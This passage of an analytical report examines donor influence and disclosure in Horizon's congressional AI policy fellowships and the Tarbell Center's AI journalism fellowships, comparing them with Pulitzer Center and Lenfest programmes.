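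Politico documented the payments in October 2023, when it found Horizon fellows working for Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, the majority leader's three main allies on AI legislation. Another fellow, who had come straight from OpenAI, worked for Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was planning a licensing system for advanced AI. Current or former fellows also worked at the departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State. Zwetsloot replied that Horizon operated independently of Open Philanthropy, but did not answer when asked how much of Horizon's money still came from there.

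Fortune (2023) retold the story, describing an organisation "covertly wielding influence" across Washington. "Covertly" goes too far, because Horizon had published fellows' biographies on its website. But a staffer who knew that a colleague came from Horizon might well not have known who funded it. David Skaggs, a former congressman who chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, told Politico that there should be full disclosure of where the fellows come from. Hosts could easily fix this by naming Horizon's main donors wherever they list a fellow.

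Coefficient is interested in policy partly because it wants governments to guard against catastrophic risks from AI. Whether it also has a financial stake is more disputed. At the time of Politico's article, Luke Muehlhauser, a senior officer for AI policy at Open Philanthropy, sat on Anthropic's board, and Moskovitz had invested in the company. Open Philanthropy said that Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic, and Moskovitz pledged to put any returns into philanthropy.

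It was also unclear which policies would have made Anthropic richer. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, argued that licensing would entrench the few companies able to comply. Mike Levine of Open Philanthropy answered that rules for the most powerful models would burden those companies and spare smaller ones. An Anthropic co-founder had also publicly opposed licensing. Raji's argument is plausible for strict licensing, but we can infer little about a donor's motives from its shares if people disagree about whether the policy would raise their price.

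Fellows certainly worked on AI policy, though their importance to it varied. Open Philanthropy had told applicants on its website that they might draft legislation, and at least two fellows attended a closed Senate forum on AI in September 2023. Young's office said its fellow worked mainly on biotechnology, and an aide to the Senate Commerce Committee said its fellow had worked largely on the CHIPS and Science Act, which subsidises American chipmaking. Blumenthal's office would not say whether its fellow was helping with the licensing plan.

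Horizon's main answer is that hosts direct the work. This matters because a senator can reject a fellow's advice or end the placement. The answer would be better if offices had other experts who could check the advice. Advisers often influence an office by deciding which problems to raise and which options to leave out of a memo, and an office that took a fellow because it lacked expertise will struggle to notice what is missing.

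Horizon also says it takes no policy positions and does not screen applicants for ideology. Nobody has produced an example of Horizon or Coefficient instructing a fellow. However, an Open Philanthropy document from August 2022 said that the programme would consider people "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks", though it also said that the programme valued ideological diversity and did not expect a particular worldview. The phrase about catastrophic risks was no longer on Horizon's fellowship page by the time of Politico's report. According to the Washington Examiner, some fellows have since published essays against heavy regulation and the more apocalyptic arguments about AI, so any ideological screening has been loose.

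Fellows also serve both parties. The Examiner counted nine in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. This is good evidence against partisanship but weaker evidence against influence on a single issue, since a donor who cared only about AI would want allies in both parties.

Raji and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, had a different worry, that talk of future catastrophe would crowd out action on bias, misinformation and privacy. Venkatasubramanian told Politico that Congress might get only one shot at AI before its attention moved on. A spokesman for RAND, which also hosts fellows, replied that analysts can and should discuss both kinds of risk. Zwetsloot said that fellows held a range of views on existential danger. Crowding out is possible because Congress has limited attention, but nobody has compared offices' AI agendas before and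 after a fellow arrived, or compared them with the agendas of similar offices that never had a fellow.

### Senator Banks and the GAIN AI Act

The Washington Examiner found that Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, hosted a Horizon fellow while his office worked with Senator Elizabeth Warren's on letters about the chipmaker Nvidia's relationship with China. In August 2025 Banks introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American customers priority over foreign ones in buying the most advanced chips. The Senate included the bill in its version of the annual defence act, but Congress left it out of the final law that December.

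The bill fits the funder's interests fairly well. Many effective altruists support limits on chip exports to China, and two profiles on Horizon's website describe fellows in other offices who worked on export controls. Anthropic also buys large numbers of advanced chips and might have gained from priority over foreign buyers. The gain could have been small if, as OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and others argued, American companies were not short of such chips.

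The fellow's part in the bill remains an inference. Banks's office did not answer when the Examiner asked about it. The fellow might have drafted the text, checked a technical definition or worked on something else. National security hawks had their own reasons to want export controls, so a Republican senator could have proposed them without a fellow's suggestion.

The case is a clear example of an apparent conflict of interest, but it is weak evidence that the fellow influenced the bill. The office's Senate filings should show when the placement took place and who paid the fellow, but not who wrote the bill. Drafts, emails or a colleague's account would be needed to establish that. If they showed that the fellow first proposed the priority rule, the case would be serious evidence of influence, though Banks might still have backed the rule because he thought it was a good idea.

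### Placements and later careers

Horizon's totals depend on what it counts. In a January 2026 job advert, it wrote that more than 80 fellows had received full-time placements since 2022 and that it was training and placing another 35 that year, its largest cohort. If all 35 found hosts, the total would now be at least 115. In the same advert, Horizon also credited the fellowship with helping "100+" experts into roles. Longterm Wiki gives a figure of over 150 professionals, which may include people from other programmes.

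Horizon put its placement rate at 100% in January and "nearly 100%" in July. Both figures are impressive, but fellows can approach many hosts, and the rate shows only that offices are glad to take fellows they don't have to pay. The number of hosts that later hired their fellows with their own money would be more informative. Some have, including the Senate Commerce Committee, which hired its fellow full-time, but Horizon's recruiting material doesn't give a total.

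*Horizon Institute for Public Service*, an undated evaluation by Founders Pledge, a charity that advises donors, reports that every fellow who had finished was still in policy or public service. Horizon had then placed just over 50 people, some of whom were still serving. In July 2026, Horizon reported that "over 90%" of alumni moved into full-time policy and government roles. It did not give the number of alumni, but it had placed just over 80 people by January, so the number is probably between 50 and 80, and one departure would change the rate by one or two percentage points.

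As with GovAI, the rate cannot show what the fellows would have done otherwise. Founders Pledge interviewed several current and former fellows, who all felt that Horizon had meaningfully affected their decision to enter public service. This is some evidence of an effect, but the sample was small, and Founders Pledge thought it was too early to judge the effect on careers with confidence.

Zwetsloot and Levine both defended Horizon to Politico by pointing to older programmes, including TechCongress, a nonprofit that places technologists in congressional offices. Those programmes show that Congress was used to relying on outsiders for technical help. They don't answer Stretton's complaint, which is about what a particular funder wants, so the same question applies to TechCongress's donors. A fair comparison of results would leave out Horizon's think tank and executive branch fellows and compare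 the share of each programme's congressional fellows who got permanent jobs on Capitol Hill.

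## Tarbell: placing reporters in newsrooms

The Tarbell Center places reporters in newsrooms, roughly as Horizon places fellows in government. Its funding is more awkward than a think tank's because its fellows report on AI companies and on the groups that criticise them, and at least one of those groups also funds Tarbell.

### From application to newsroom

Applications for the 2027–28 fellowship closed on 22 November 2026. According to Tarbell Center's *Fellowship*, candidates do a work test in December or January, then interview with Tarbell in January or February. Newsrooms interview the remaining candidates in February and March, so editors have a say in who joins them, but only among people Tarbell has already approved. Tarbell expects to settle the list of fellows by late March.

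From 7 June to 6 August 2027, fellows take a full-time remote course in AI and the basics of journalism, with guest lectures and graded assignments. They then meet for a one-week summit of talks and workshops, provisionally on 16–20 August. From September 2027 to May 2028, they work as full-time reporters in their host newsrooms. Some fellows stay for another year, and Tarbell has paid for some of these extensions.

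Salaries range from $75,000 to $120,000, depending on experience and the cost of living in the host's city. Senior fellows, who need at least seven years' professional experience and a strong record, get $115,000 to $135,000. The previous call offered $60,000 to $80,000, or $90,000 to $110,000 for senior fellows (Roush, 2026, *Tarbell program for AI reporting seeks applicants*). The new rates should make the fellowship more attractive to reporters who already have jobs.

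The partner newsrooms are in Hong Kong, London and five American cities. Past hosts include CBS News, MIT Technology Review, Time and The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a British nonprofit newsroom. The fellowship grew from 7 fellows in 2024 to 16 in 2025, according to the Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*. Tarbell planned to take 20 in 2026, five of them senior.

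There is less evidence about results. In a 2025 fundraising appeal, the Tarbell Center reported that 42% of its full-time fellowship alumni had moved into journalism jobs at leading outlets. The figure excludes freelancers and fellows whose extensions Tarbell funds, so it is a better indication than most alumni statistics of whether newsrooms will pay for these reporters themselves. But Tarbell had made only 25 early-career placements by then. If those include the 2025 cohort, the percentage may be based on about a dozen alumni.

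Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher whom several fellows had approached for articles, wrote that they often asked better questions than their senior colleagues and made far fewer factual errors. He was recommending a $10,000 donation at the time, but he had seen their work first-hand and stressed that he wasn't praising articles for agreeing with him. In a review of AI nonprofits, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought journalism in general should be better, but he had no trouble finding technology coverage and wondered whether people who want to do this work need fellowships. Blind ratings of the articles would be better evidence than either opinion.

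### Leaders and donors

Cillian Crosson, the executive director, founded Tarbell in 2022 after going through Charity Entrepreneurship, an incubator for nonprofits. Sawyer Bernath, the operations director, used to run the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, which supports academics. Others come from mainstream newsrooms. Leah Harrison, whom the 2025 appeal lists as partnerships director, spent over two decades at Bloomberg. Shakeel Hashim, who edits Tarbell's publication Transformer, was a news editor at The Economist.

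Tarbell has received $25,993,457 from 11 funders since 2022, according to *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, its entry in Trace. Trace is a database of AI safety grants run by Manifund, a charitable funding platform. Coefficient Giving gave $23.1 million (89%) and Jaan Tallinn gave $2.1 million (8%). The EA Infrastructure Fund, an effective altruist grantmaker, gave about $590,000, and the Future of Life Institute gave $150,000.

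The count of 11 funders makes Tarbell's support look broader than it is. Six of them gave $28,650 in total through Manifund. Tarbell returned all of it in September 2026 because Manifund had hired Caroline Ellison, who pleaded guilty to fraud over the collapse of FTX. Trace still includes the money. It also omits several donors that appear in Civic Tech Field Guide's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, such as the Robert and Virginia Shiller Foundation. Even if the missing donors gave another $2 million in total, Coefficient's share would stay above 80%.

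The funders' pages confirm part of this record. The Future of Life Institute's *Tarbell* (2025) lists the same $150,000. Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient was then called, recommended $575,000 for the fellowship and for Training for Good, a nonprofit that Crosson had co-founded. A later copy of that notice, in Longterm Wiki's *Training for Good*, lists $999,000 after an update in February 2025. These notices cover at most about $1 million of Coefficient's total, so the evidence for the rest comes from Trace.

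In October 2026 Tarbell announced a programme that will grant at least $10 million to newsrooms and new media ventures by the end of 2027. *Tarbell Center offers $10M in grants for AI journalism* (Roush, 2026) reports that the first two grants are $250,000 to NPR's Power and Influence team and $480,000 to *Machine Gods*, a twice-weekly show that Casey Newton and Kevin Roose make in partnership with NPR. Applications close on 11 December. Twenty fellows at $100,000 each would cost $2 million a year, so these grants could soon matter more to AI coverage than the fellowship does.

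### What an editorial firewall allows

An editorial firewall is a rule that funders have no say over what journalists cover or how. Some American newsrooms use standard wording from the Institute for Nonprofit News. Retraction Watch's *Our Editorial Independence Policy*, for example, separates news decisions from all sources of revenue and gives donors no right to review articles.

The standard still lets donors pay for coverage of a subject. JJIE, a site that covers juvenile justice, uses the same wording in its *Editorial Independence* policy and adds that it may consider donations for "particular topics". Mother Jones' *Editorial Standards and Practices* also allows gifts for broad topics if the newsroom keeps full control of the coverage. A donor who wants more reporting on the dangers of AI can therefore pay for an AI reporter without breaching the firewall.

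Critics of Tarbell tend not to distinguish between three claims: that funders dictate stories, that they influence which subjects get reporters, and that readers don't learn who paid. Even if a news outlet's firewall completely prevented funders from dictating stories, the other two claims could both be true.

### The NBC News story

The best-known test is NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025), which a Tarbell fellow wrote. It reported that at least seven nonprofits critical of OpenAI had received subpoenas in the company's legal fight with Elon Musk. The nonprofits considered the demands too broad and a form of intimidation. OpenAI complained privately to NBC that the Future of Life Institute, one of the groups in the story, helped to fund the programme paying the reporter, and NBC quietly added a disclosure, according to Tani.

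Nobody has produced evidence that a funder dictated the story. Tani reports that OpenAI objected to who had funded the reporting, not to the reporting itself. The Future of Life Institute's grant was for a Tarbell scheme, separate from the fellowship, that pays established journalists for particular projects. That weakens the link but doesn't remove it, because a grant to one programme can free up money for another. The grant was less than 1% of what Trace records, although its share was probably higher in October 2025, before the most recent grants arrived.

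Crosson told Semafor that Tarbell "never directs coverage, assignments, or angles". Naina Bajekal, Coefficient's communications director and a former executive editor of Time, said that Coefficient is not involved in coverage decisions. Both have an interest in denying influence, but people familiar with the arrangements at NBC, Bloomberg and Vox Media, which owns The Verge, also said that fellows answer to the outlets' editors. These people would not discuss the fellowship on the record. An executive at another outlet that had worked with Tarbell thought OpenAI should have been examining itself instead of looking for a conspiracy.

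Fellows could still tailor their work without being told to, especially if they hoped Tarbell would pay for a second year. Their published work is some evidence against this. Tani notes that their scoops have included stories favourable to AI and stories critical of both OpenAI and Anthropic. The stories critical of Anthropic are the strongest evidence, given Coefficient's ties to the company.

The claim that funders influence which subjects get reporters is much stronger, and Tarbell's fundraising supports it. Tarbell told donors in its 2025 appeal that newsrooms would probably not cover AI urgently enough unless somebody intervened. One reason it gave was that journalists doubted AI could transform society within 20 years or pose risks on that scale. *Applications for the 2026 Tarbell Fellowship are open*, a notice on an effective altruism website, said that journalists can "drive engagement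 with specific policy proposals". Tarbell says it selects fellows for "journalistic excellence and understanding of AI, not ideological alignment". But someone who thinks the risks are exaggerated may disagree with Tarbell about what counts as understanding AI.

The Dossier's *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch*, a hostile article in a partisan newsletter, makes the argument more sharply. It mainly criticizes Tarbell's reporting grants, for which a panel judges pitches and Tarbell's staff decide when the judges disagree. The article argues that choosing which pitches to fund is itself editorial power, even if nobody at Tarbell sees a draft. This is right about the reporting grants, where Tarbell picks among proposed stories. It applies less to the fellowship, where Tarbell picks people and an editor then decides what they cover. The new institutional grants fall in between, because newsrooms make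 all the editorial decisions but Tarbell has published a list of priority subjects that includes frontier AI companies, lobbying, AI incidents and China.

At NBC, the money probably affected who was in the newsroom. The fellow arrived in September 2025, a month before NBC announced major layoffs, according to the Washington Examiner. NBC might not have paid for another AI reporter then. It is harder to tell whether NBC would have missed the subpoena story without the fellow, because seven unhappy nonprofits would probably have found another journalist to talk to. It would help to know whether the fellow or an editor proposed the story.

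The Washington Examiner also reviewed articles by the 2025 fellows and found that AI safety and regulation were among their most frequent subjects. The fellows wrote about chatbots and self-harm, deepfakes, models that mislead their users, and the energy that data centres consume. The newspaper did not compare them with other AI reporters, who were covering many of the same subjects. Several of these subjects, such as cheating and energy use, are not especially associated with effective altruism.

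The critics were right about disclosure when the NBC story first ran, because it did not tell readers that a group in the story helped to fund the reporter's programme. NBC added a note disclosing this only after the company in the story complained. Tarbell publishes a list of its donors and refuses anonymous gifts of more than $10,000, which helps readers who already know that Tarbell paid for the reporter. Transformer, Tarbell's own publication, discloses the relationship whenever it reports on a funder or interviews someone who works for one, under its *Editorial standards and ethics*. Host newsrooms could adopt the same rule, and could add a line below every fellow's articles about AI naming Coefficient as the main donor.

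Semafor took on a Tarbell fellow in 2025 but ended the agreement after several weeks without publishing any of the fellow's work. Tani, Semafor's media editor, discloses this but does not explain it. He thinks the fellows have done interesting work and that OpenAI deserves scrutiny. But with trust in the media so low, he thinks editors may want to think twice about reporters paid by an outside group with a point of view. He asked an expert on nonprofit media ethics, who declined to give an opinion because of ties to one of the organisations involved.

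American public television has applied a stricter standard. PBS tells producers to avoid even a public perception that funders have influenced their work. According to the journalism magazine CJR, the New York station WNET returned a gift from the Arnold Foundation less than three months after the series it funded began, to remove any impression that the foundation's interests had affected the reporting. By that standard, NBC should have turned down a Tarbell fellow, or at least kept the fellow away from stories about Tarbell's donors. Cases like WNET's are rare, though, and a newsroom that applied the standard consistently would have to refuse much other charitable money.

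### Other donors in the newsroom

Journalism programmes with quite different views of AI have similar problems. The Pulitzer Center, an American nonprofit that supports reporting, runs an AI Accountability Fellowship. The Lenfest Institute, which supports local news, uses OpenAI's money to place AI engineers in newsrooms.

| | Tarbell | Pulitzer Center | Lenfest Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fellow's work | Reports on AI for a host | Investigates AI's effects on communities | Builds AI tools for a newsroom |
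| Length | 9 months, after training | 10 months | 2 years |
| Latest size | 20 fellows planned for 2026 | 9 fellows | 11 newsrooms so far |
| Money | Salary of $75,000 to $135,000 | Up to $25,000 per fellow | $10 million from OpenAI for the next round |
| Donors | Mainly Coefficient Giving | MacArthur and Ford foundations, Omidyar Network and others | OpenAI, with Microsoft in the first round |

The Pulitzer Center is open about its point of view. Its *As Big Tech's Warnings Make Headlines, Meet the New AI Accountability Fellows* accuses large technology companies of "pushing inevitability and extinction narratives" and says the center supports reporting on the "real and current impact" of AI. Moskovitz, by contrast, signed a 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The Pulitzer Center also asks each fellow for an "impact plan" to bring the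 findings to communities and policymakers, which is closer to advocacy than what most newsrooms would ask of a reporter. One of this year's fellows works at The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, which has also hosted Tarbell fellows. An outlet that takes reporters from both programmes is less exposed to one donor's view of AI.

The Pulitzer Center's donors have financial interests too. Omidyar Network, the philanthropic organisation of eBay's founder, has invested in Anthropic and paid for a Guardian series on how AI is changing work and power. *The Guardian's funding relationship with liberal group Omidyar raises conflict of interest* (2026) reports that The Guardian did not disclose the investment when the series began and added a note later. The article appeared in BizPac Review, a conservative site that obviously dislikes both The Guardian and Omidyar. As at NBC, the omission is evidence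 of poor disclosure but not of interference with the reporting.

OpenAI, which complained about NBC's reporter, is itself a large donor to newsrooms. Half of its new $10 million for Lenfest is in cash and half is in credits for its own products, according to Abu-Fadel (2026), in *OpenAI adds another $10 million to Lenfest AI fellowships*. The fellows do not cover AI. One at The Philadelphia Inquirer built a chatbot that searches the paper's archives. OpenAI therefore has less direct influence over who reports on it than Tarbell's donors have over who reports on AI. But a newspaper that relies on OpenAI for an engineer and cheap software has a reason to stay on good terms with the company. The Inquirer's technology chief said he would much rather run projects on the credits than on his "own dime". Disclosure is also harder than at NBC. The gift supports the newsroom's tools rather than a particular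 reporter, so the paper would have to mention it in every article about OpenAI.
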